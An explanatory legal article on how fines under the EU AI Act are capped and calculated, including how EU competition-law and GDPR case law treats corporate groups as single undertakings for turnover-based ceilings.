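# Fines under the EU AI Act: how likely they are, and how turnover-based fines apply to corporate groups

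## What fines does the EU AI Act provide for, and who can impose them?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin to apply in stages over several years. Regulators can fine companies that break it. For large companies, the highest possible fine is a percentage of worldwide turnover (total sales revenue in a financial year, before costs), which comes to billions of euros for the biggest AI developers. It is uncertain how likely such fines are, how large they will be, and whether the percentage applies to one company's turnover or to that of its whole group.

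The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants, or the software in a surgical robot. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers build many different systems on one model. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of such models.

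The rules for AI systems get stricter as the risk rises. The Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, are legal but subject to detailed requirements. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mainly require disclosure, and most other systems are subject to few requirements or none. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

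Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The Act covers any provider that places systems or models on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

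National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and, since July 2026, has also supervised certain AI systems.

The percentages in the Act set the highest fine the law allows in a case. The fine a regulator imposes is usually far lower, since it has to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, among other things. Neither of the Act's two main fining articles sets a minimum. The large figures in commentary are nearly always maximums too, rather than forecasts. For example, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum of 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent.

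Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a new fining power over AI systems, with a higher ceiling than the one it had over models. Older guides to the Act's penalties leave this out. The regulation began as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a larger package that would also amend the EU's data protection law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers split the AI part off and fast-tracked it to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect on 2 August. The rest of the package is still under negotiation.

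### The three tiers of Article 99

Article 99 is the main penalty provision for AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 99*, a copy of the amended text on a website run by a non-profit that works on AI risk, has three tiers:

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of worldwide annual turnover | Turnover at which the percentage takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A banned practice (Article 5) | €35 million | 7% | €500 million |
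| Listed duties on high-risk systems, duties of notified bodies, transparency duties | €15 million | 3% | €500 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million | 1% | €750 million |

(A notified body is an independent testing organisation that checks certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.)

For most companies the ceiling is the fixed sum or the percentage, "whichever is higher". With F for the fixed sum, r for the percentage and T for worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

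ceiling = max(F, r × T)

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover exceeds the fixed sum divided by the percentage. This threshold is €500 million in both the top tier (€35 million / 0.07) and the middle tier (€15 million / 0.03), and €750 million in the bottom tier (€7.5 million / 0.01). Below the threshold, the fixed sum is the maximum, and it can be severe relative to the company's size. At a turnover of €100 million, the top-tier maximum of €35 million is 35% of annual sales. Above the threshold, the maximum rises in proportion to turnover, without limit. A company with €50 billion in sales faces a fine of up to €3.5 billion for a banned practice.

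The percentage applies only if the offender is an "undertaking", a term from EU competition law for an economic unit that carries on a business and may consist of several companies. The ceiling can be several times higher if the turnover T covers the whole group rather than a single company. For an offender that is not an undertaking, such as a private individual, the ceiling is the fixed sum.

The middle tier of fines covers listed duties of providers, importers, distributors, deployers, authorised representatives (the EU agents of foreign providers) and notified bodies, as well as the transparency rules of Article 50. The Omnibus added duties for companies along the supply chain to cooperate. The list omits some obligations, such as the Article 4 duty to support AI literacy among staff. Article 99 leaves the penalties for those to each Member State, which must have rules for "any infringement"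 of the Act.

### National authorities

Under Article 99, each of the 27 Member States must write the penalties into national law, notify the Commission of them and report every year on the fines it has issued. Each state also decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

Market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on the market, enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Where a country's legal system calls for it, a court imposes the fine instead, provided the effect is equivalent.

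Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, and many were late. In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. The list marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption at national level. A country with a blank entry may still have an authority, but the blank suggests that fines there will not come quickly. Marcelin also reports a concern among researchers that such a decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that missed the deadline.

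The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions, but the maximum fines are much lower. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a maximum of €750,000 for an institution that breaks the transparency rules, compared with €15 million or 3% of turnover for a company.

### The Commission and general-purpose models

Only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the Act, and it does so under Article 101. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, current as of 27 July 2026, has four grounds for a fine. The provider must have, intentionally or negligently:

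- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, such as the documentation and copyright duties;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, which can go as far as withdrawing the model from the market;
- failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation under Article 92.

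One ceiling covers all four: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for providers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access for evaluations. Christoph's guide to the AI Office's powers, which is useful on most other points, wrongly reports one of 1% or €7.5 million. The error most likely comes from the bottom tier of Article 99, which has those figures but concerns wrong information given to national authorities and notified bodies. On Christoph's estimate for Alphabet, the maximum fine for refusing an information request is above €9 billion, whereas a 1% tier would make it around €3 billion. The difference matters to what regulators are doing now, since information requests come early in the process. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates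 the first formal ones to 24 August 2026.

Article 101 also differs from Article 99 in requiring the Commission to find intent or negligence before it can fine a model provider. Article 99 lists intent and negligence only among the factors to consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be.

A second difference concerns periodic penalty payments, which are charged for each day a company fails to obey an order. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on fixing amounts, but it sets no rate and does not empower the Commission to impose them. The mention looks like a drafting leftover. Under this article, if a model provider stalls, the Commission can threaten a fine but not a daily charge.

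Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Commission has set out this procedure in a separate implementing regulation. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The AI Office and AI systems

The Omnibus created a fining power in Article 75c and gave it to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* reproduces the Act's definition, under which any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission can therefore impose fines under both Article 101 and Article 75c.

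The power covers only some systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, has the new Article 75(1), which makes the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of two groups:

- AI systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider developed both, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking. The obvious case is a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it.
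- AI systems that constitute, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The Commission's original proposal, as Marcelin summarised it in March 2026, required the system and the model to come from the same provider. Under that wording, a group could have changed its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The final text prevents this by adding the words about the same undertaking.

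National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even when one company built both the model and the system. These are AI in products under EU safety legislation, AI in critical infrastructure, systems used in the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also mostly supervise customers. If a retailer puts another company's chatbot on its website, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer and a national authority supervises the retailer.

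In this area, the AI Office applies the tiers of Article 99, including the top one, so the maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of turnover or €35 million. Summaries of the AI Office's powers can suggest a lower maximum. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, told clients on 3 August 2026 that the AI Office could now enforce both the rules for general-purpose models and the rules on prohibited practices, and then gave the maximum fine as €15 million or 3%. That is correct for models, but it is less than half the maximum for a banned practice in a company's own chatbot. By Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's turnover, 7% would be more than €21 billion, whereas 3% would be more than €9 billion.

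Article 75c is also broader than Article 99 in the middle tier, because its 3% ceiling applies to an infringement of any applicable provision of the Act, not only those listed in Article 99. For example, a company that ignores the AI literacy duty faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if the AI Office supervises its system, but whatever penalty its national law provides if a national authority does. The same tier covers companies that break a commitment the AI Office has made binding or disobey one of its decisions.

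Somewhat oddly, a company that refuses an AI Office order to hand over information about its chatbot faces a higher maximum fine (3%) than one that gives a misleading answer (1%). This is because refusing means disobeying a decision, while Article 75c puts wrong information in the lowest tier. For information about the underlying model, Article 101 sets the ceiling at 3% in both cases.

Article 75c does provide for daily penalties. The AI Office can use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer an information request made by decision, take corrective action, keep its binding commitments or comply with a finding of infringement. The wording of the limit is clumsy. Each day's penalty may reach 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", measured over the previous financial year. Read literally, the second half would allow 5% of a whole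 year's turnover every day, which would consume a year's sales in 20 days. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover:

maximum daily penalty = 0.05 × T / 365

For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, this is about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, the penalties take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover, so they matter much more in a long dispute than in a short one. Article 75c sets no cap on the total.

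The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement work, including staff costs, from an offending company. For a large developer, this amount will be small compared with any fine.

### Small companies

For small companies Article 99 reverses the rule. The ceiling for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), start-ups included, is the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower, in all three tiers:

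ceiling = min(F, r × T)

The Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, but only in the two lower tiers. For a banned practice, a small mid-cap faces the same maximum fine as a large company, €35 million or more.

The Act takes both definitions from existing Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. According to the recitals to the Omnibus (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), the extension is meant to keep growing companies from suddenly facing the rules for large enterprises. They still face those rules in the top tier of fines. For a banned practice, an SME with a turnover of €50 million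 has a ceiling of €3.5 million, which rises to €35 million once it grows into a small mid-cap.

Because Article 75c borrows the Article 99 tiers along with their exceptions, small companies get the same relief from the AI Office when it supervises one of their systems. Article 101 has no equivalent. The ceilings below apply both rules to four invented companies:

| Company and turnover | Banned practice | Other listed breach | Wrong information (Article 99) | Any ground in Article 101 |
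| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SME, €10 million | €0.7 million | €0.3 million | €0.1 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
| Larger company, €400 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | €15 million |
| Larger company, €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €600 million | €200 million | €600 million |

The first row shows a strange result. A start-up with €10 million in annual sales that trains its own general-purpose model and sells a chatbot built on it can be fined at most €700,000 if the chatbot engages in a banned practice. If it supplies incomplete information about the model, it can be fined up to €15 million, one and a half times its annual sales. If the start-up had no sales, the lower-of-two rule, taken literally, would reduce the ceiling for the chatbot to zero, while the ceiling for the model would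 stay at €15 million.

The Commission is unlikely to fine such a company anything close to €15 million, because Article 101 requires it to consider proportionality. But the company's protection depends on the Commission's judgement and the Court's review, whereas Article 99 would have set a hard limit. Young AI companies are the most likely to be affected, because a model developer can raise and spend large sums for years before it has much revenue.

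### When each power and duty begins

A ceiling matters only once both the duty and the power to enforce it apply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the amended timetable, and transitional rules elsewhere in the Act add a few dates for products already on the market:

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
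| 2 August 2025 | Article 99; duties for new general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 101; the enforcement powers of the AI Office and national authorities; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
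| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety legislation |

The Act's duties have generally applied before they could be enforced. The first bans applied six months before the penalties in Article 99 did. Article 99 then applied for a year before the Act's chapter on market surveillance, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for both the bans and the rules on general-purpose models. Providers of new general-purpose models likewise had legal duties for a year before they could be fined. Wilson Sonsini notes that for models released before August 2025, the duties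 generally do not apply until August 2027. The Commission therefore first has to establish which of a provider's models the duties already cover.

The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, carries fines in the 7% tier. It covers more than the "nudification" apps that prompted it. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore fall under the ban. The AI Office would handle the case if the generator runs on its developer's own model or is part of a very large platform. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make the prohibited material.

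By contrast, most of the middle tier of Article 99 cannot be used yet. Nearly all the duties it covers concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, national authorities can use this tier only for breaches of the transparency rules and failings by notified bodies. After that, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

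## When does EU law treat a corporate group as one undertaking?

The AI Act takes the word "undertaking" from EU competition law, as data protection law did before it. Competition law needs the concept because a large business is usually a group of companies, sometimes hundreds, and each is a separate legal person, meaning it can hold rights and be sued in its own name. If regulators could fine only the company whose staff broke the law, based only on that company's turnover, groups could keep fines low by putting risky business into small subsidiaries.

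Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (unrelated to Article 101 of the AI Act) bans cartels, and Article 102 bans abuses of a dominant market position. Both bans apply to undertakings, a term the treaty does not define. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined it in *Höfner* (1991), a case about a public employment agency. According to the official summary on Lexploria, a legal database, an undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed. The agency qualified because matching workers with employers is an economic activity.

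This definition depends on what an organisation does rather than its legal form, so several companies can make up one economic unit. The leading judgment on such groups is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009).

The Commission enforces the two bans under Regulation 1/2003. Article 23(2) lets it fine undertakings that break them intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Fines* page gives the ceiling as 10% of the undertaking's total turnover in the business year before the decision. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation offers no fixed sum as an alternative:

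ceiling = 0.10 × T

### Who did it, who pays, and whose turnover counts

Discussions of group fines often run three questions together. Competition law answers them separately, and it looks at a different moment for the ceiling than for the infringement:

| Question | Answer | Time that matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who committed the infringement? | The undertaking, as an economic unit | While the infringement lasted |
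| Who must pay the fine? | The legal persons in that unit to which the Commission addresses its decision | While the infringement lasted |
| Whose turnover sets the ceiling? | That of the undertaking responsible for the fine, or for the relevant part of it | The business year before the decision |

An economic unit has no legal existence, so nobody can serve papers on it or collect money from it, and the Commission has to name actual companies. It usually names both the parent and the subsidiary that took part in the infringement, and makes them jointly and severally liable, which means it can demand the whole fine from either.

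All three answers usually lead to the same group. They lead to different groups when a company changes owners between the start of the infringement and the decision, and the difference can then amount to tens of millions of euros.

### The test of decisive influence

A parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary. In *Akzo*, the Court asked whether the subsidiary decides its own conduct on the market or carries out the parent's instructions in all material respects.

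The Commission first looks at who holds the subsidiary's shares and voting rights. It must then show that the parent was able to exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary and actually did so, as Botteman and Patsa explain in *The construct of parental company liability*. It does not have to show that the parent took part in the infringement or knew of it.

Ownership matters mostly because it determines how much the Commission has to prove. If the parent owns the whole subsidiary, the Commission can presume that the parent used its power over it. If the parent owns half or less, the Commission needs evidence that it did so.

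That evidence can come from almost any part of the relationship between parent and subsidiary, because the Commission and the courts must consider all the relevant economic, organisational and legal links. The Court rejected an argument by Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, that only influence over commercial policy in the strict sense, such as pricing and distribution, should count. It held that conduct on the market is only one sign of an economic unit. It declined to give a complete list of the relevant links, since they vary from case to case.

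### The presumption for wholly owned subsidiaries

*Akzo* concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. Several companies in the Akzo Nobel group had taken part. The group's parent company, Akzo Nobel NV, had not, but it owned all of them directly or through other subsidiaries. In 2004 the Commission fined the parent and four subsidiaries €20.99 million, jointly and severally.

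The parent appealed, arguing that the Commission needed some indication beyond full ownership that the parent had actually steered the subsidiaries. The Court rejected this argument. A parent that owns 100% of a subsidiary can exercise decisive influence over it, and the law presumes that it does. The Commission therefore needs to prove only the shareholding. To rebut the presumption, the parent must show that the subsidiary acts independently on the market.

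The group's worldwide turnover in 2003 was €13 billion, so the ceiling was €1.3 billion, over 60 times the actual fine. The companies had also argued before the lower court that the fine exceeded 10% of the turnover of one subsidiary, Akzo Nobel Functional Chemicals, which would mean that subsidiary's turnover was below €210 million. The lower court rejected the argument, and the companies did not pursue it on appeal.

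The presumption also covers chains of companies and holdings slightly below 100%. According to *Parental Liability*, a note on the Goldman Sachs litigation by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the presumption applies where a parent owns all or almost all of an intermediate company that owns all or almost all of the subsidiary. At the time of the note, "almost all" had never meant less than 93%.

A parent can rebut the presumption with any evidence about its links to the subsidiary, but Covington's *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement* (2018) notes that this is very difficult in practice. The paper's full title includes the question of whether the presumption has become irrebuttable. Part of the difficulty is that the parent has to prove that it did not exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary. Ordinary corporate reports, budgets and board appointments also suggest that it did.

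Some parent companies have won on procedural grounds. When Air Liquide, a French industrial gas company, contested its liability for a wholly owned subsidiary, the General Court (the EU's lower court) ruled in its favour because the Commission had dismissed its evidence as insufficient without explaining why. Soulier Avocats' *Parental liability presumption rebuttal* points out that the court did not assess whether the evidence was sufficient. The ruling requires the Commission to explain its decisions more fully, but it gives other parent companies little guidance on what evidence would convince a court.

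### Goldman Sachs and the financial investor

Between 2005 and 2009 the American investment bank Goldman Sachs was the indirect parent of Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables, through a private equity fund. Prysmian belonged to a cartel. Simmons & Simmons' *Parental liability of investment funds for cartel practices* puts Prysmian's total fine at about €105 million. The Commission made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for €37.3 million of it.

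The fund owned all of Prysmian for only the first 41 days. Its share then fell to about 91% and later to about 84%, below the level at which the presumption had previously applied. Goldman Sachs's own interest in the fund was only about 33%. But it controlled 100% of the votes attached to Prysmian's shares until the company listed on the stock market in May 2007.

In *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021), the European Court of Justice ruled that having all the votes was enough for the presumption to apply. The presumption rests on the control that full ownership implies, and a shareholder with all the votes has the same control, so it made no difference how much of the fund the bank owned. Goldman Sachs objected that a share register is easy to check, whereas it can be hard to find out who controls the votes. The Court accepted that this is sometimes true, but a parent that has acquired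 every vote in a company can hardly be unaware of it.

The bank's rebuttal also failed. Prysmian's board had publicly declared the company independent, but the courts wanted concrete evidence of how it made decisions.

The period after the listing is arguably more worrying for investors, because the bank remained liable until January 2009 even though the presumption no longer applied. The fund's stake had dropped to about 46% and, by November 2007, to about 26%, but the Commission had evidence of actual influence. The board chosen before the listing stayed in place, the bank's people sat on Prysmian's strategic committee, and Prysmian sent the bank monthly reports. Only three of the ten directors were the bank's employees, but the General Court found that the bank had links with at least half the board.

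Goldman Sachs also relied on case law under which a pure financial investor is not liable. The General Court accepted the Commission's view that the bank had behaved like an industrial owner. An investor that wants this protection has to stay out of running the business, which is difficult for private equity funds that make money by changing how companies operate.

### Does the presumption punish parents without fault?

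The main objection to this doctrine is that a parent can owe millions for an infringement it did not take part in or know about. Akzo Nobel called this strict liability (liability without fault) and argued that it violated the principle that penalties are personal. Constantine Cannon's *A warning for corporate parents in the EU's Akzo Nobel case* says the judgment is directly contrary to a fundamental principle of American law, that a corporation can limit its liability by setting up subsidiaries.

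The Court held in *Akzo* that competition law applies the principle of personal responsibility to the economic unit, so a unit that commits an infringement must answer for it. The Court did not regard the parent's liability as strict, because the parent belongs to that unit and exercises decisive influence over the companies that took part in the infringement.

In *Goldman Sachs* the Court added that the presumption balances the aim of stopping cartels and preventing new ones against the presumption of innocence, the rule that only the offender should be penalised, legal certainty and the rights of the defence. The Commission has also given a practical reason for putting the burden of proof on the parent, which is that the group holds all the information about how it works internally.

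The first answer is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that an economic unit can be at fault. The parent's shareholders and creditors bear the loss, and the law treats the parent as a separate person for nearly every other purpose. The argument about balance is better, but it depends on the parent having a realistic chance to rebut the presumption. The harder this is in practice, the closer the rule comes to strict liability, which the Court said it was not. Still, a parent that owns a whole company appoints its directors and takes its profits, so it is not unreasonable to expect the parent to prevent a cartel there.

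### Joint ventures and minority stakes

When two parents share a company equally, neither can run it alone, so it is less obvious that either has decisive influence. The leading cases concern DuPont Dow Elastomers, a joint venture between the American chemicals companies DuPont and Dow. According to the European Court of Justice's DuPont judgment, DuPont transferred its synthetic rubber business to the venture in April 1996 and bought Dow's half in 2005. The venture took part in a cartel until 2002.

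Dow argued that a 50% owner can block its partner's proposals but cannot impose its own, so the joint venture cannot be carrying out that owner's instructions. Dow also argued that a company with several joint ventures would belong to several undertakings at once, each with a different partner, which it called a paradox.

Both parents and their joint venture can form a single undertaking for the purpose of establishing liability, but only if the Commission has shown that both parents did in fact exercise decisive influence over the joint venture, according to the law report in Inner Temple Library's *The Dow Chemical Co v Commission of the European Union* (2013), a case Dow lost. Covington's *Parents' liability for antitrust infringements of 50:50 JVs* (2013) stresses that being able to exercise that influence is not enough. Decisive influence is not presumed from a 50% shareholding.

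Dow and DuPont also relied on EU merger law, which treats some joint ventures as autonomous businesses. According to Slaughter and May's *ECJ confirms parent companies may be held liable for JV competition infringements*, the Court replied that a joint venture can run its own daily operations and still depend on its parents for strategic decisions.

Companies within one undertaking can be liable for different amounts. In this case, the European Court of Justice records that Dow and DuPont were jointly liable for €44.25 million, and that Dow alone owed a further €4.425 million. The extra 10% was added as a deterrent because Dow had a large turnover outside the rubber business.

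Smaller stakes can also be enough. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, describes a joint venture in which Hitachi, Fuji and Meidensha held 50%, 30% and 20%. The Commission held Hitachi and the Fuji companies liable but did not fine Meidensha. In Fuji's case, the General Court considered an agreement that required the shareholders to agree on important decisions, managers who held posts at both the parent and the subsidiary, and a supply relationship between the two companies. There is no fixed percentage threshold, and a 30% shareholder is at greater risk if it has a veto and its own people in management.

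Wolters Kluwer's *50:50 joint ventures* observes that bringing in the parent companies raises the maximum fine the Commission can impose. This gives the Commission a financial reason to make the effort.

### Companies bought or sold along the way

If a group buys a company that is already in a cartel, the company has been part of two different undertakings during one infringement. In *YKK and Others v Commission* (2014), the European Court of Justice decided whose turnover caps the fine for the period before the purchase.

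Stocko, a German maker of press studs and other fasteners, belonged to a price cartel from May 1991 to March 2001. The Japanese zip manufacturer YKK bought 76% of Stocko in 1995 and the rest in March 1997. The Commission held YKK responsible only from March 1997. It fined Stocko €68.25 million and made YKK jointly liable for €49 million of this. Stocko alone was liable for the remaining €19.25 million, which covered the earlier years.

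Stocko's own turnover was €34.91 million in 2006, the year before the decision, so the part of the fine it owed alone was 55% of its annual turnover. The Commission considered this lawful because it had calculated a single ceiling from the turnover of the whole YKK group. It argued that the ceiling reflects ability to pay at the time of the decision, when Stocko belonged to a large group. A buyer takes on that risk and can negotiate compensation from the seller.

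The Court rejected this because "undertaking" must mean the same thing when the Commission assigns responsibility and when it applies the ceiling. Before March 1997, Stocko and YKK were two undertakings, so only Stocko's turnover could cap the fine for that period. The Commission also conceded that it could not collect that part of the fine from YKK if Stocko failed to pay, which weakened its argument about the group's resources. The Court cut the €19.25 million to €3.491 million, 10% of Stocko's turnover, and then took off 20% for cooperation, leaving €2.79 million.

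YKK had not contested the ceiling on the other €49 million, so Stocko remained jointly liable for a sum 1.4 times its own annual turnover. A subsidiary's own size no longer limits the fine once it is part of a larger undertaking.

The group's size could still affect the fine for the earlier period. The Commission had multiplied the fine by 1.25 for deterrence because of the group's resources, and the Court allowed this. Deterrence concerns future conduct, so the Commission may consider the undertaking as it exists on the day of the decision. The increased fine still cannot exceed the ceiling.

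An invented example shows the effect. A subsidiary takes part in a cartel for six years, and a group buys all of it after the second year. In the year before the decision the subsidiary has a turnover of €200 million and the whole group €10 billion. Before applying any ceiling, the Commission arrives at a fine of €15 million for each year:

| | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine before the ceiling | €30 million | €60 million |
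| Turnover that counts | €200 million | €10 billion |
| Ceiling (10%) | €20 million | €1 billion |
| Fine after the ceiling | €20 million | €60 million |
| Who is liable | Subsidiary alone | Subsidiary and parent, jointly |

The total is €80 million, of which the Commission can collect at most €60 million from the parent. Under the single group ceiling that the Court rejected in *YKK*, the total would have been €90 million. If the subsidiary had stayed independent throughout, its ceiling would have been €20 million for all six years. By the Court's reasoning, its ceiling would also be €20 million if the group had bought the subsidiary after the cartel ended, and the parent would owe nothing.

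The Court applied the same rule to Laufen Austria, a company that the Roca group acquired. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, Roca's turnover could not be used to set the ceiling on the fine for the period when Laufen Austria was solely responsible.

Selling or breaking up a group can also change the maximum fine. SP and its parent Lucchini formed one undertaking during their infringement but separated before the Commission adopted its decision. Lexgo's *The General Court overturned SP fine for erroneous application* reports that the Commission should have capped each company's fine based on that company's own turnover in the preceding year. SP had no turnover that year, so its cap was zero and the court annulled its entire fine.

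### From parent to subsidiary

In all these cases, the parent was held responsible for its subsidiary's conduct. *Sumal* raised the possibility that a subsidiary could be held responsible for its parent's. A Spanish company, Sumal, had bought two trucks from Mercedes Benz Trucks España between 1997 and 1999. In 2016 the Commission found that the seller's German parent, Daimler, had taken part in a truck cartel. Sumal sued the Spanish subsidiary for €22,204.35 in damages. *Red pill or blue pill* (López Usatorre, 2021) notes that the Commission had not addressed its decision to that subsidiary.

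The European Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allows such claims under two conditions. The claimant must prove that economic, organisational and legal links unite the parent and the subsidiary, and that there is a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the subject of the infringement. To meet the second condition, Sumal had to show, in principle, that the cartel covered the same products that the subsidiary sold. The subsidiary may deny that it belongs to the undertaking, but it cannot reopen the Commission's finding that the infringement took place.

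The second condition could affect fines as well as damages. In a group that sells trucks and insurance, for example, the insurance subsidiary has no specific link to a truck cartel. Mondaq's *The Sumal judgement* concludes that one group can contain several economic units, each including the parent, and suggests this may change whose turnover counts.

There is a good argument for that view. In *YKK* the Court held that "undertaking" must mean the same thing when deciding who is responsible for an infringement and when calculating the ceiling on the fine. In *Sumal* it gave the term the same meaning for damages and for fines. Together, the judgments suggest that if the insurance company is outside the undertaking that ran the cartel, its sales should not raise the ceiling.

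On the other hand, Article 23(2) refers to "total turnover", and the Commission's fining guidelines allow a higher fine for undertakings with large sales beyond the products concerned, as happened to Dow. That increase makes sense only if an undertaking can include unrelated business. *Sumal* was about damages, so the Court did not have to decide this question for fines. The Commission will probably keep counting the whole group's turnover until a court stops it, but a diversified group with a small business in the affected market has a strong reason to challenge this in court.

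## How are data protection fines calculated for companies in groups?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018 and is a close precedent for the AI Act's fines. Its ceilings take the same form, a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, and its term "undertaking" comes from competition law. In a cartel case, the undertaking determines both who is responsible and how high the fine can go, whereas under the GDPR it matters only for the amount.

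Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Some fall on processors, which handle data for a controller, as a payroll firm does for an employer. Supervisory authorities in each member state enforce the rules and can issue warnings, reprimands, orders and fines. In Denmark, the courts impose the fines as criminal penalties, because Danish law does not let the authority impose them itself.

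### Article 83 and recital 150

Article 83 of the GDPR has two main tiers of fines:

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties of controllers and processors, such as keeping data secure | €10 million | 2% |
| Basic principles of processing, people's rights over their data, orders from the authority | €20 million | 4% |

For an undertaking, the ceiling is the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, as it is for most companies under the AI Act. In both tiers, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a body that is not an undertaking, such as a town council, the ceiling is the fixed sum, unless national law has its own rules for public bodies. There is no minimum fine. The AI Act uses the lower figure for small companies, but Article 83 does not, so a corner shop has the same €20 million ceiling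 as a supermarket chain with sales of €450 million.

Article 83 does not define "undertaking". The definition comes from recital 150, which refers to the EU treaty's competition law bans on cartels and abuse of dominance. This left some room for argument, because a recital is weaker authority than an article, and Article 4(18) defines a similar word, "enterprise", as a natural or legal person engaged in an economic activity, which suggests a single company. *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, treats the two terms as distinct and uses the competition law meaning of "undertaking" for fines.

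### Deutsche Wohnen: fining the company directly

Deutsche Wohnen is a listed property company in Berlin that holds about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries. In 2017 the Berlin data protection authority found that companies in the group were storing tenants' data, including tax and health insurance details, in an archive. The authority could not establish whether the storage was necessary or whether there were safeguards to ensure deletion. It asked Deutsche Wohnen to erase the documents, but the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined Deutsche Wohnen €14.385 million for an intentional infringement, and added 15 fines of €3,000 to €17,000 for keeping the data of individual tenants.

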